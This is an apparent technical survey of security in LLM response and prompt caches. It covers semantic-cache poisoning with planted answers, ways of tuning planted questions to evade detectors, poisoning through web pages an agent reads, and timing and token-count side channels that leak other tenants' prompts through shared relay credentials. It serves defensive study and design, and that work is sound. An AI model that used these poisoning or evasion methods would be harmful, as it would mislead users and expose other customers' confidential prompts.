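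Entries in the cloud tests expired after ten seconds, so an attacker would have to keep planting them. The short expiry limits the damage for a rare question, but ten seconds may be enough when thousands of people are asking the same question about the day's news.

The semantic-cache test in *Cache Me, Catch You* used a more varied set of victim requests, consisting of 100 differently worded requests to cancel a subscription, taken from a customer-service dataset. The planted answers recommended a competitor's product. With GPTCache's default threshold, an average of 66% of the requests hit a planted entry, with a maximum of 72%. Writing 500 such entries cost about $0.75. But the test cache contained only planted entries. In a real cache, requests could also match legitimate answers to the same question, as they could in Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests.

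Some systems embed the question together with the documents retrieved for it. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, this raised the average similarity between requests from about 0.77 to 0.83, probably because the requests shared long passages. An attacker then needed 100 planted entries instead of 500 for a comparable effect.

### Filtering by tenant before the search

That result supports the earlier warning about adding "tenant: acme" to the text that the platform embeds. If changing the name of a revenue measure leaves the similarity at 0.96, changing the name of a company may do so too. An attacker can also look for text that cancels out the label's effect. Tenants and permissions need an exact comparison that no amount of similarity can override:

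$$\text{hit} \iff \exists i:\; t_i = t \,\land\, g_i = g \,\land\, \cos(E(q), E(q_i)) \geq \tau$$

Here $t$ is the tenant and $g$ is the hash of the requester's effective permissions. The policy version and the order number belong in the formula in the same way.

The order of searching and filtering also matters. GPTCache fetches a few of the nearest entries, five in Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests, and then picks the best. Suppose the five entries nearest to a Birch clerk's question all belong to Acme. If the platform filters by tenant only after the search, it discards all five and reports a miss, even though Birch's own valid entry was sixth. Arceo and Narsing warn of the same effect in document search, where other tenants' documents crowd out the right ones as the collection grows. They recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search.

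A late filter is also a weaker barrier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to control access in document search, and the same choices exist for a semantic cache:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate collection for each group | The search can't reach another group's data | The number of collections grows quickly as boundaries multiply |
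| One collection, filtered during the search | Most databases support it | A policy change may require new labels on every item |
| One collection, filtered after the search | It is the easiest to build | If the filter fails, nothing else stops the data |

Acme's platform could reasonably keep a separate collection for each tenant and filter by permissions and policy version during the search. The number of collections then grows only with the number of customers.

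With these filters, Birch's staff can't plant anything that reaches Acme. But Cole has the same tenant and permissions as the other 49 clerks at Acme, so an answer that Cole plants can reach all of them. The customer chat is worse, because anyone can open it and everyone who does is inside Acme's tenant.

Giving each user a separate cache would stop this, and Zhang and colleagues discuss it as the direct remedy. But it would also remove most of the cache's benefit. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so most of a semantic cache's hits come from sharing. Several groups have therefore tried to keep the cache shared and detect the planted entries instead.

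### Detecting planted answers

Raising the similarity threshold is the easiest defence to try. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, planted entries got far fewer hits once the threshold passed 0.75, though legitimate entries lost hits too. But Wu, Wang and colleagues, whose planted requests were closer to their targets, saw little change until the threshold passed 0.95, where the cache would miss many ordinary paraphrases.

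Salting adds secret text to every question before the platform embeds it, so that attackers can't predict the embedding with their own copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that salting reduced the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. The secret shifts all the embeddings in a similar way, so questions that were close together mostly stay close. A secret is much more effective in an ordinary hash, because it changes every output unpredictably.

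Wu, Wang and colleagues tested filters that check each stored question by itself for signs of an attack. The filters' average F1 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.53. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The planted questions looked harmless, and the problem became visible only when the cache returned the answer to someone who had asked something else. The researchers' own detector therefore uses a small language model to measure how surprising the stored answer is as a reply to the new question, and it scored about 0.87. It works best on factual questions. They acknowledge that it may miss a planted recommendation for an obscure brand, because that is a natural reply to a question like "What is the best VR device today?"

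That score also came from attacks that didn't try to evade the detector. When *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned the planted questions to read fluently, 41 to 72% of them got past the detector, depending on the type of attack.

Their alternative checks the stored answer, because attackers control the stored question but have less control over the answer. When the cache finds a match, a model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. This cut the success rate of most planted entries from 80–95% to 0–4%, although 14% of one type still got through. The cache kept 93% of its harmless hits and, by Liang and colleagues' estimate, 73–97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache.

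Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache almost always catches an attack if the planted answer differs clearly in meaning from the right one and the difference shows in its opening words. Both conditions can fail. When they had the model give the correct answer first and the malicious content afterwards, 17% of all attempts succeeded. A wrong answer can also begin almost exactly like the right one, as "The refund limit is $80" and "The refund limit is $40" do.

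*Similarity Is Not Validity* tested several defences, mostly on answers of this second kind, which state a wrong fact in ordinary words. It set each defence to reject about 5% of valid hits and measured the share of planted entries blocked:

| Defence | Question reworded to steer the answer | Wrong answer added to the question | Computer-generated text added | Extra time per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
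| Higher threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | None |
| Salting | 38% | 61% | 100% | None |
| LaCache | 39% | 37% | 100% | 109 ms |
| A language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with an answer check | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

The last row is the study's own method. A planted question usually consists of the target question plus something extra, so removing the extra part should bring it closer to what the victim asked. An honest paraphrase usually gets further away when it loses words. The method tries many shortened versions $s$ of the stored question $k$ and computes

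$$DG(k, q) = \max_s \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q))$$

A clearly positive value is suspicious, but removing a harmless phrase like "please answer briefly" can also produce one. The method therefore rejects the hit only if the removed text also seems to have influenced the stored answer. It computes the embeddings of the shortened versions when it stores the entry, so a later hit takes little extra time.

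LaCache looks nearly perfect in one study and poor in the other. Part of the difference may come from the planted answers. Liang and colleagues mixed wrong facts with advertisements, refusals and malicious links, which are probably easier to distinguish from an honest answer. Each group also found that its own method worked best overall, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Deletion Gain does little to prevent wrong hits that occur without an attacker. On the LMArena prompts, it rejected about 31% of all hits. Since 84% of the original hits were invalid, a rough calculation suggests that nearly four in five of the remaining hits were too.

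Both methods have a further problem with agents. Deletion Gain assumes that everything the attacker wrote is in the stored question. If the agent read a malicious web page while working, the stored question can be harmless even though the answer is the attacker's. LaCache has to write the opening of a new answer, but a model can't start answering "Can we refund order 1042?" until the agent has looked up the order, so the platform would have to run at least some of the tool calls that the cache was supposed to avoid.

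### Who wrote the entry

Since detection is unreliable, a shared cache also needs a rule about whose entries a person may receive. The earlier check on an entry's readers protects secrets, but protecting those readers from planted answers requires a check in the other direction. If $W$ is everyone who influenced an entry, and $T(u)$ is everyone whose input user $u$ is prepared to rely on, then the cache may return the entry to $u$ only if

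$$W \subseteq T(u)$$

$W$ includes the person who asked the original question and the source of anything the agent read to answer it. A platform that already labels data as "trusted" or "suspicious" can store the label with the cache entry and use it for this check.

For Acme, $T(u)$ could be simple. Staff may reuse answers from other staff with the same permissions, but never answers from the customer chat. Customers may reuse only their own answers and those Acme has approved. A dishonest clerk could still mislead other clerks. Acme may accept that risk for questions about delivery times but not for those about refund limits, where it can restrict reuse to the person who asked.

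The partition that all tenants share needs the strictest rule. The answer to "What does 'chargeback' mean?" contains no secrets, so any tenant may read it. But if any tenant's users can write to that partition, one of them can plant an answer for everybody, and the tenant filter won't help because the partition has no tenant. The platform should fill it from a list of questions it has chosen and answered itself, and users' requests should only read from it.

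Exact matching reduces the risk further. An attacker who adds an instruction to "Can we refund order 1042?" changes the key, so someone who types the plain question won't get the planted answer. The attacker can then only plant an answer through documents, web pages and earlier messages that affect the answer but aren't in the key.

Storing the writer's identity with every entry is also useful, even where the platform doesn't restrict reuse by writer. If Acme discovers that someone has stolen Cole's password, it can delete everything his account put into the cache. Without that record, it would have to empty the whole cache or wait for every entry to expire.

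## What do agent frameworks, gateways and protocols put in their keys?

Most companies use a cache that comes with a gateway, framework or protocol library, and its default settings determine which fields go into the key. Their engineers need to know what the default key contains, whether they have to supply an identity, and who shares entries if they turn the cache on without changing any settings.

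### The web's older rules

Web caches had this problem long before LLMs. Under the IETF's HTTP standard, a cache key contains at least the request's method and address. Many caches store only responses to GET requests, so they use the address alone as the key. If Mara and Cole both open `/orders/1042`, their requests have the same key, and the cache needs other rules to avoid serving Mara's page to Cole.

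A server can mark a response `private`. A shared cache, which serves more than one user, must not store that response, but Mara's own browser may.

A server can also send a `Vary` header, which lists the request headers that must match before the cache can reuse a response. With `Vary: Authorization`, the cache can't reuse a page fetched with Mara's access token for a request that carries Cole's. If the first request lacked a listed header, the second must lack it too, and `Vary: *` never matches. As in Vesta's two-stage lookup, the cache gets the list of relevant inputs only with the result. If the server's developer forgets to list a header, the cache doesn't compare that header between requests.

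Programs usually send an access token in a header called `Authorization`. A shared cache must not reuse a response to a request with that header unless the response carries a `public`, `s-maxage` or `must-revalidate` instruction. This rule protects users even when the developer forgets to forbid reuse.

The last of these, `must-revalidate`, permits sharing until a response expires and restricts reuse only after that. This is easy to miss because the name sounds like a restriction. If a developer adds it as a precaution to Mara's order page, with a TTL of ten minutes, a shared cache may give that page to Cole during those ten minutes. The similar instruction `proxy-revalidate` doesn't have this effect, and in an error report, zhangph (2026) asks for a note in the standard to explain the difference.

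The rule also covers only the `Authorization` header. Many websites recognise users by a cookie instead, and a cookie doesn't stop a shared cache from storing the page.

HTTP's caching rules are little help to LLM gateways. Programs normally send prompts by POST, a method that can change things on the server, and the standard requires a cache to forward such requests instead of answering them. A gateway that answers a repeated prompt from its own store is working outside those rules, so it needs its own rule for credentials.

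### The Model Context Protocol's key

The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 borrows the words "public" and "private" from HTTP. It requires servers to attach caching hints to the complete results of six operations:

| Operation | What it returns |
| --- | --- |
| `server/discover` | A description of the server |
| `tools/list` | The tools an agent can call |
| `prompts/list` | Ready-made prompts |
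| `resources/list` | Files and records an agent can read |
| `resources/templates/list` | Address patterns for such resources |
| `resources/read` | The contents of one resource |

The key is the operation's name plus any parameters that affect the result. For `resources/read`, the parameter is the resource's address. For a long list, it is a cursor that marks the page.

When Mara and Cole each request `tools/list`, their cache keys are identical, even if Mara's list includes a tool that Cole's doesn't. The scope hint, `cacheScope`, has to keep their results separate. It restricts "private" results to one authorisation context, such as one access token. All pages of a list must have the same scope.

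The other hint, `ttlMs`, is the TTL in milliseconds. A value of 300,000 lets a client reuse the result for five minutes, and 0 makes it stale at once. The TTL is an estimate, since the server may change the data sooner. If the server then sends a notification, the client must treat the entry as stale immediately.

A client may also use a stale entry when fetching a new copy fails, for example during an outage. But if Mara has lost access and the server refuses her request, a client that treats the refusal like an outage will show her the old copy. The official Python toolkit avoids this by never serving an expired entry.

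The specification says clients must not cache a result if the server asked for more input before returning it, because that input isn't part of the key. Suppose Acme's server asks for a case number before it releases an order's fraud notes. Mara's client repeats its request with the number attached, and the server returns the notes. If the client cached them, the stored copy would also match a later request with a different case number or none.

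Access control remains the server's job. If a server wrongly marks Mara's tool list "public", a gateway may give it to Cole's agent, which then learns that a tool for opening fraud notes exists. The server must still refuse if Cole's agent calls that tool. It is also a mistake to assume that Cole can't call the tool because it is hidden from his list.

### When nobody sets the scope

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind these hints, is inconsistent about whether the scope can be omitted. A comment in the data definition makes "public" the default, but the compatibility section makes the field mandatory because "there is no safe default for older servers". The current specification also requires the field and gives no default.

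A server that omits both hints does little harm, because clients should treat a missing TTL as zero. But if a server sends a five-minute TTL and no scope, a gateway built to follow the comment could give one user's data to everybody for five minutes.

The official toolkits have the opposite default. The Python toolkit marks results private and immediately stale. A beta version of the TypeScript toolkit also defaults to "private", according to the Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses*.

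They differ on the client's side. In both, each client normally keeps its own entries in memory. A gateway may instead connect many clients to one shared store, and then needs a partition for each user:

| | Python toolkit | TypeScript toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared store without a partition | Not allowed | Allowed, and can give one user's private data to another |
| "Public" entries | Stay in one partition unless the developer opts in to sharing | Shared between partitions |

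The TypeScript documentation calls the partition mandatory when a store serves several principals. But a developer who hasn't read that far gets a program that runs normally while leaking data between principals. The Python documentation also explains why it is cautious about public entries. If a server mislabels one tenant's data as public, a client that relies on the label will pass the data to other tenants.

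Both toolkits suggest using the token's subject, which identifies the user, as the partition. This is coarser than the specification's example of one cache per token, so Mara keeps her entries when her token is renewed. But it has the same fault as a key that contains only "mara", because her own token and her agent's more limited one share a subject.

The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK adds two fields that the specification's key lacks, the server's address and the protocol version. It uses the address almost exactly as the developer typed it. Treating two spellings of one address as different servers only causes extra cache misses, whereas normalizing too aggressively could treat addresses with `?tenant=a` and `?tenant=b` as the same server.

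### Hosted gateways

Azure API Management is a Microsoft gateway that companies put in front of their own or other firms' services. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of large language model API requests* describes the gateway's semantic cache as it worked in preview. An administrator has to set a similarity threshold and name an embedding service, but `vary-by`, the setting that separates callers, is optional. Without it, one caller's question can match an answer stored for any other caller of the same API.

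Microsoft's example sets `vary-by` to the caller's subscription ID. A subscription usually belongs to an application, so if the support platform has one subscription, Acme and Birch share it. The administrator can write a different expression, such as one that reads the tenant from a verified token. If there are several expressions, the gateway concatenates their values into what Microsoft calls a unique combination. As with `acme` and `24 orders`, the combination is unique only if something marks where each value ends.

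Another option, off by default, makes the gateway ignore system messages (the standing instructions at the top of a prompt) when it compares questions. If Acme put its refund limit in those instructions and turned the option on, changing the limit would no longer affect the match.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses exact matching. According to Cloudflare's *Caching*, its default key is a SHA-256 hash of:

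- the model provider
- the address of the service
- the model's name
- the credential sent to the provider
- the full body of the request

Caching is off by default. Of the hosted gateways here, this one has the most careful exact-match key, because it automatically includes a credential and the whole request body. But the credential identifies whoever pays the model provider. If a platform makes all its calls with one provider key, the cache keys for Cole and the Birch clerk contain the same credential value.

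A developer can also replace the whole key. If a request has the header `cf-aig-cache-key: responseA`, any later request with the same header gets the stored answer. Cloudflare leaves it to the developer to use the label only for requests with equivalent answers. Labelling requests `order-1042`, for example, would remove both the credential and the question from the key. The answer would stay cached for five minutes by default, or up to a month if the developer chose.

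MuleSoft, another gateway vendor, makes comparing identity optional in its semantic cache. Whoever configures the cache can choose to compare the user or agent ID, the client ID and the provider under "Advanced Settings".

TrueFoundry says its own gateway uses a better arrangement, in which the tenant ID, system prompt and model must match exactly and only the user's last message is tested for similarity. In a second article, it describes automatic separation by user, with an optional namespace for tenants. Both accounts come from the vendor, but the design follows the earlier rule that requests from different tenants should never match, however similar they are.

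### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway whose login cache once used only the first 20 characters of a token, also caches model answers. According to LiteLLM's gateway documentation, its exact-match caches use a hash of the whole request. An early-2025 copy of the code, kept by the research project GeneNetwork, shows what that meant in practice:

1. The code goes through the request's parameters and keeps those on a list of known model settings.
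2. It joins their names and values into one string.
3. It hashes the string with SHA-256.
4. It puts a namespace in front if there is one.

None of these steps uses the authenticated caller's identity, although the gateway has identified them. LiteLLM charges each request to an API key, a user, a team and an organisation.

A 2024 version of LiteLLM's code on Hugging Face lists 15 parameters, including `user`, which the calling application can use to name the person it is acting for. Mara and Cole get different keys if the support platform always fills in this field from the login, but they share a key if the platform leaves it out. LiteLLM puts the value in the key without checking it, so a caller who controls the field can enter anyone's name.

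The namespace has a similar weakness. It is empty by default, and in the 2025 code a namespace in the request overrides the one the administrator configured. A caller can therefore choose which namespace to read, unless something in front of the cache removes that field.

A list of parameters to include also goes out of date when a model API gains a new setting. Until somebody adds the setting to the list, the key omits it, and requests that differ only in that setting share an answer. LiteLLM fixed such an omission in 2026, in a change that CodSpeed lists as *fix(caching): add Responses API params to cache key allow-list*. Cloudflare's full-body hash is safer because a new setting changes the key and causes a miss.

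The 2025 code has an even looser rule for audio files. It identifies a recording by its checksum, a value computed from the contents, but uses the file's name if the request has no checksum. If two customers each sent a recording called `call.mp3` without a checksum, both recordings would have the same key, and one customer could receive the other's transcript.

For ordinary text, leaving identity out of the key matters less in LiteLLM's cache than in an answer cache in front of the agent. LiteLLM sits between the agent and the model, where the prompt for a final answer usually already contains the right company's order. On the agent's first step, Cole's prompt and the Birch clerk's may be identical, but the stored output is only a tool call, which the platform still has to run with the right permissions.

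A semantic cache lacks that protection because it can match prompts that aren't identical. LiteLLM warns in its documentation that semantic caching "goes badly wrong" on agent traffic. This is probably because the prompts for consecutive steps of an agent's loop have nearly identical embeddings.

LiteLLM separates callers in its semantic caches. According to its library documentation, the default scope covers the gateway key, team and organisation, and a stricter setting adds the end user. Kortam explains in *Semantic Caching on Valkey and AWS ElastiCache* that the version for the Valkey database stores this scope in its own field, beside the embedding. The early-2025 code has no scope setting. For exact-match caches, the documentation still offers only the optional namespace, and its example of a custom key joins the model, messages and two model settings but includes nothing that identifies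 the caller.

### Keys in application code

LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications, looks up cached answers by two strings, the prompt and a description of the model and its settings. Neither has a place for the user. *Source code for ooai_llm.cache* shows that the ooai-llm package works around this by adding a namespace to the model description. A developer has to pass a namespace to create the cache, but the code changes a blank value to `default`, so all applications that read the tenant from an empty setting share the same namespace.

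Oscar, a Google project that builds agents to help maintain open-source software, has the most interesting key for policies. Its source code, by The Go Authors (2024), caches two kinds of result:

| Result | Key |
| --- | --- |
| A model's answer | Model name, plus a hash of the required output format and the prompts |
| A check of some text against policies | Checker's name, plus a hash of the policies, the text and any prompts behind it |

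Hashing the policies themselves serves the same purpose as a policy version, without anyone having to remember to increase a number. If Acme built its key this way, changing the limit from $80 to $40 would automatically change the hash. However, the hash covers only what the code passes to it. If the checker's developers change how it applies a policy without renaming the checker, old results still match.

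Oscar's hash also has the joining fault. The code writes the text and then the prompts to the hash with no separator, so checking the text "ab" with no prompt gives the same key as checking "a" with the prompt "b".

Neither key identifies a user. That is probably fine for an agent that works on public bug reports, because anyone is allowed to read the data behind its answers, but the same code would be unsafe on a support platform.

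heartbit-core, a framework for agents written in the Rust language, offers two functions for making a key. `compute_key` uses the system prompt, the messages and the names of the tools. `compute_key_scoped` takes the same inputs and an optional namespace, for which the comments suggest the tenant and user IDs. A comment marked "SECURITY" warns that a program shared between tenants must separate their requests, or one tenant could get another's answer. Yet `compute_key` simply calls the other function without a namespace, so that older programs keep working.

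An automated test confirms that two namespaces produce different keys. It would still pass if every developer called the function without one.

The key also leaves out the model's name, so a request to an expensive model can get a cheap model's answer. It includes the tools' names but not their definitions. Entries have no TTL, so they stay until newer ones push them out or the program clears the cache. The hash function, FNV-1a, produces 64 bits and isn't designed to resist attack. An accidental collision is extremely unlikely with the 100 or so entries the cache is meant for, but an attacker who controls the messages could look for one. The namespace wouldn't prevent this because it is hashed together with the messages.

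### Optional scoping

| System | Default key or match | Identity | Who shares if the developer only turns the cache on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTP shared cache | Method and address | A request with an `Authorization` header blocks reuse | Nobody, for requests with that header |
| MCP Python toolkit | Operation, parameters, server, protocol version | Required for a shared store | Nobody, as each client has its own store |
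| MCP TypeScript toolkit | Operation, parameters, server | Optional | Nobody, until clients share a store |
| Azure API Management | Similar prompt | Optional | Everyone using the API |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Provider, address, model, credential, full body | Provider credential | Everyone behind that credential |
| LiteLLM, exact match (2025 code) | Listed model settings | Optional | Everyone using the gateway |
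| LiteLLM, semantic | Similar prompt | Gateway key, team and organisation | Everyone behind one gateway key |
| LangChain | Prompt and model description | None | Everyone using the store |
| Oscar | Model, output format, prompts | None | Everyone |
| heartbit-core | System prompt, messages, tool names | Optional | Everyone using the program |

Where identity is an optional part of the cache key, leaving it out is unsafe but takes less code, and a simple test doesn't reveal the problem. LiteLLM's quick-start guide tells developers to send the same request twice with the same API key and check that the second answer comes from the cache. That test passes whether or not the cache separates tenants. Finding the fault requires sending the same request from two accounts and checking that the second request misses the cache.

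Making the scope optional is defensible, because a program with one user has no tenant to name and a compulsory field breaks existing code. But developers of such programs could just as easily write "shared" explicitly, and then a forgotten value would cause an error or a miss. fastapi-semcache, a semantic cache for Python web services, has a setting called `require_cache_scope` that makes a request without a scope find nothing and store nothing. The setting is off by default, so such requests normally all share one set of entries.

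None of the default keys in the table contains the requester's effective permissions, and only Oscar's policy checks respond to a change of policy. When a gateway adds an identity by default, it uses one it already has. Cloudflare uses the provider credential, and LiteLLM uses the gateway key. On the support platform, both may belong to the platform, in which case Mara, Cole and the Birch clerk would all have the same identity in the cache key.

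## How can a user's identity be lost before a shared provider cache?

The model provider has its own prefix cache, so turning off a gateway's answer cache doesn't solve the problem of the shared credential. The provider computes its cache keys from the prompt and the identity on the request it receives. If a gateway has replaced the user's identity with its own, the provider can't recover the original.

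Suppose Alice and Bob work for rival companies and have separate accounts with the same relay, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests to model providers. The relay checks Alice's login, bills her account, and sends her prompt to OpenAI under its own credential. It does the same for Bob. To OpenAI, both requests come from one customer, the relay. If Alice and Bob send the same long prompt, Bob's request can hit the cache entry that Alice's created.

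Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, traced where relays lose this identity and tested what other customers can learn as a result.

### The identity at the last hop

They describe the identity that the provider's cache uses as a tuple:

$$I_x = (c, n, m, \rho, s, p, r)_x, \qquad x \in \{L, W\}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $c$ | The account or credential that the provider recognises |
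| $n$ | A namespace, if the request carries one |
| $m$ | The model or deployment |
| $\rho$ | The provider's internal route |
| $s$ | An affinity value, which steers related requests to the same server |
| $p$ | The part of the relay's credential pool that the request used |
| $r$ | A handle for a stored cache object, on services that use them |

$L$ stands for the lookup and $W$ for the write. The two can have different values even within one request, for example after a retry, so the relay has to protect both. If Alice's lookups carried her identity but her writes didn't, her entries would be stored where other customers could find them.

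The tuple has no field for the relay's customer, so Alice's identity affects it only if the relay maps her identity to a separate credential or namespace and every later step passes that value on unchanged.

### A test with four requests

Sun and colleagues check for cache sharing with four requests. They generate two long random texts, $P$ and $P'$, that nobody has sent before. Alice sends $P$, Bob sends $P$, Alice sends $P$ again, and Bob sends $P'$. After each request, they record how many input tokens the provider read from its cache.

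| Cached tokens | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| $[0, h, h, 0]$ | Bob's request read an entry for Alice's text, so the two share a cache |
| $[0, 0, h, 0]$ | The cache worked for Alice, but Bob's request didn't reach her entry |
| $[0, 0, 0, 0]$ | The cache may not have stored anything, so the trial is inconclusive |
| Above 0 in the first or last place | Something other than $P$ is producing hits, so the trial is invalid |

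Without Alice's second request, a zero for Bob could mean that the cache stored nothing. Bob's last request rules out hits on text that every prompt shares, such as instructions the relay adds.

Even a clear result applies only to the direction, route and time tested. A relay can send the next request to a different provider or use a different credential.

### What a hit reveals

As with any prefix cache, Bob learns from a hit only that someone with the same cache identity recently sent text he already has. He receives none of Alice's text.

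If Bob has a copy of a rival's confidential instructions, a cache hit confirms that somebody is using them. If he has a prompt that supposedly leaked, a hit suggests that it is genuine. The hit doesn't reveal Alice's identity, but Bob can guess it if only a few customers share the cache.

The minimum length for caching means Bob has to match the first 1,024 tokens or so exactly. But agent software starts its prompts with long instructions and tool definitions, which are often public. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prompts from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that were the same on every run. Bob can copy these tokens and add the text he wants to check.

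Relays often tell customers how many tokens came from the cache. OpenRouter's documentation describes a `cached_tokens` count in every response and a `cache_discount` field with the money saved. If a relay removed the count, customers could still infer a cache hit from the lower price or the faster reply.

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* explains how reply speed alone can reveal what another user asked. One user asks a travel assistant for an itinerary for "Orlando in August". Another tries several cities and months and gets a faster reply for that combination. The same method can reveal text that the application added. If the application puts the current date after the question, an attacker can try different dates to find out when the other user asked. If it adds documents that only some users may read, a fast reply can confirm what is in them.

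Timing is a much noisier signal than a token count. In one of *CacheProbe*'s tests, requests that hit the cache at the provider Groq took longer on average (0.766 seconds) than those that missed (0.460 seconds). Sun and colleagues looked back at 380 responses that arrived all at once instead of word by word, and found that response times separated hits from misses barely better than chance.

### Providers fixed the first version of this problem

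In 2024, Bob often didn't need a relay, because some providers shared cache entries among all their users. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to test 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found that 8 cached prompts, and 7 of those 8 shared entries this way. At least five providers then made changes.

Providers now document narrower limits:

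| Service | Who can share a prefix cache |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region |
| Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | One organisation or one project |
| Google's Gemini API | One project |

A workspace is a subdivision of a customer's Anthropic account, with its own credentials and spending limits. The entry for Claude on Google Cloud is unclear because Anthropic gives the boundary as the organisation, while Google Cloud's documentation gives it as the project. A company that relies on the narrower project boundary should test it.

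These limits help only if the provider's customer is also the party that needs protection. *CacheProbe* tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter (a large relay) and three providers behind it. For each arrangement, it sent 250 pairs of requests with 4,096-token prompts. In each pair, the attacker's prompt matched the first 95% of the victim's.

| Provider | Two accounts, direct | Two OpenRouter accounts | Two OpenRouter accounts, each with its own provider key |
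| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groq | No sharing found | Hits in 100% of requests that followed a victim's | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Hits in 4.8% | No sharing found |

The providers' own separation therefore worked, and OpenRouter's shared credentials bypassed it. *CacheProbe*'s author reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply to an invitation to view it.

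OpenRouter tries to send each account's later requests to the provider that served the earlier ones, so that they can use a warm cache. This use of the account only selects a provider and doesn't limit which cache entries the provider may reuse once the request arrives under OpenRouter's credential.

### Where five gateways lose the customer

*CacheProbe* compared whole setups. When a customer supplies their own key, the route, available capacity and scheduling may change along with the credential. Sun and colleagues therefore examined five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. They read the source code to predict which identity would reach the provider, recorded the requests that left each gateway, and then ran the four-request test with real models.

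All five can reserve a provider credential for one customer, but by default they choose credentials based on such things as model, group or route. Three repeat this choice for every request, so if an operator buys ten credentials to separate ten customers, each customer's prompts gradually spread across all ten.

With two customers behind one credential, every gateway gave $[0, 1408, 1408, 0]$ with OpenAI and $[0, h, h, 0]$ with Anthropic, where $h$ was between 1,066 and 1,074. The researchers confirmed that all four requests reached the provider and came back with different responses, which rules out an answer cache inside the gateway.

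Sharing also requires the gateway to let customers create cache entries. OpenAI creates them automatically for long prompts, while Anthropic creates them only for requests that ask for caching. Gemini has a separate command for creating a cache, and four of the five gateways rejected it. LiteLLM forwarded it only after the operator granted permission. Gemini also caches some prompts automatically, but none of the valid tests found sharing through this automatic caching.

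To find out what controlled the sharing, the researchers changed one part of the identity at a time:

| Arrangement | Trials in which Bob read Alice's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Same account, same namespace | 5 of 5 |
| Same account, different namespaces | 0 of 5 |
| Different accounts, same namespace | 0 of 5 |
| Relay happened to pick the same credential from a pool of two | 3 of 3 |
| Relay happened to pick different credentials | 0 of 3 |
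| Two relays in a row, with one identity for both customers | 1 of 1 |
| Two relays, where the inner one overwrites the customer's identity | 1 of 1 |
| Two relays, where the inner one preserves it | 0 of 1 |

The first three rows come from direct tests at a provider that the paper doesn't name. They are the strongest evidence in the table because the researchers assigned the 15 trials at random. If the namespace made no difference, five hits against five misses would occur by chance in 2 of the 252 possible arrangements, or 0.8% of the time. The credential-pool result is weaker, because three against three would occur by chance 10% of the time and because the gateway chose those credentials itself.

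The nested relays matter because a relay often buys capacity from another relay. If the outer relay gives Alice and Bob different namespaces but the inner relay replaces both with its own, Alice and Bob share a cache even though the outer relay separated them correctly. The researchers tested each arrangement only once with a real provider, then repeated it with five new prompts, using a local program in place of the provider. The program recorded the namespace it received, which matched the prediction every time.

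A gateway can preserve identity on one route and lose it on another. Sub2API's general OpenAI route passed on whatever cache key the caller supplied, and two callers with the same key got $[0, 185, 185, 0]$. Its route for xAI's Grok models derived a namespace from each customer's login key and gave $[0, 0, 184, 0]$. Testing one route therefore doesn't show that the whole product is safe.

### How common is sharing on OpenRouter?

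Sun and colleagues repeated *CacheProbe*'s comparison on one OpenRouter route. Bob read Alice's cache entry in all five trials when both used OpenRouter's credential, but in none of five when each supplied a separate provider key. The second result shows that this provider did not share one cache among all its customers.

They then took every eligible closed chat model that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during one week, from 26 July to 1 August 2026. This gave 28 models, chosen before anyone knew the results:

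| Result | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Sharing between accounts on at least one route | 12 |
| No sharing on the tested route | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28, and for 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These figures measure the models' popularity, not the share of requests exposed, because a model can have several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts. But only one of the other models gave a valid negative result, so they provide almost no evidence of separation.

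Smaller relays had the same problem. Of four independent services that ran NewAPI or Sub2API, three had at least one route with sharing. So did two services whose software the researchers couldn't identify.

### More customers than separate caches

A relay can keep customers from sharing a cache by giving each one a separate domain, meaning an account or subdivision whose cache the provider keeps apart from others. But a relay can obtain only a limited number of domains. If it has $N$ customers and $D$ domains, and $N > D$, some customers must share a domain, however carefully the operator configures the software.

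Several keys from one OpenAI organisation count as one domain, because OpenAI's boundary is the organisation. A customer can't create another organisation without asking OpenAI. Anthropic's workspaces are easier to obtain. Sun and colleagues reported a limit of 100 per organisation in August 2026, but Anthropic's *Workspaces* now gives a default limit of 1,000, which customers can ask to raise. Some gateways run on consumer subscriptions, which can't be subdivided, so each provides only one domain.

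The best a relay can do is to spread its customers evenly. If $a$ is the whole-number part of $N/D$ and $b$ is the remainder, the number of pairs that share a domain is

$$\Pi(N, D) = b\binom{a+1}{2} + (D - b)\binom{a}{2}$$

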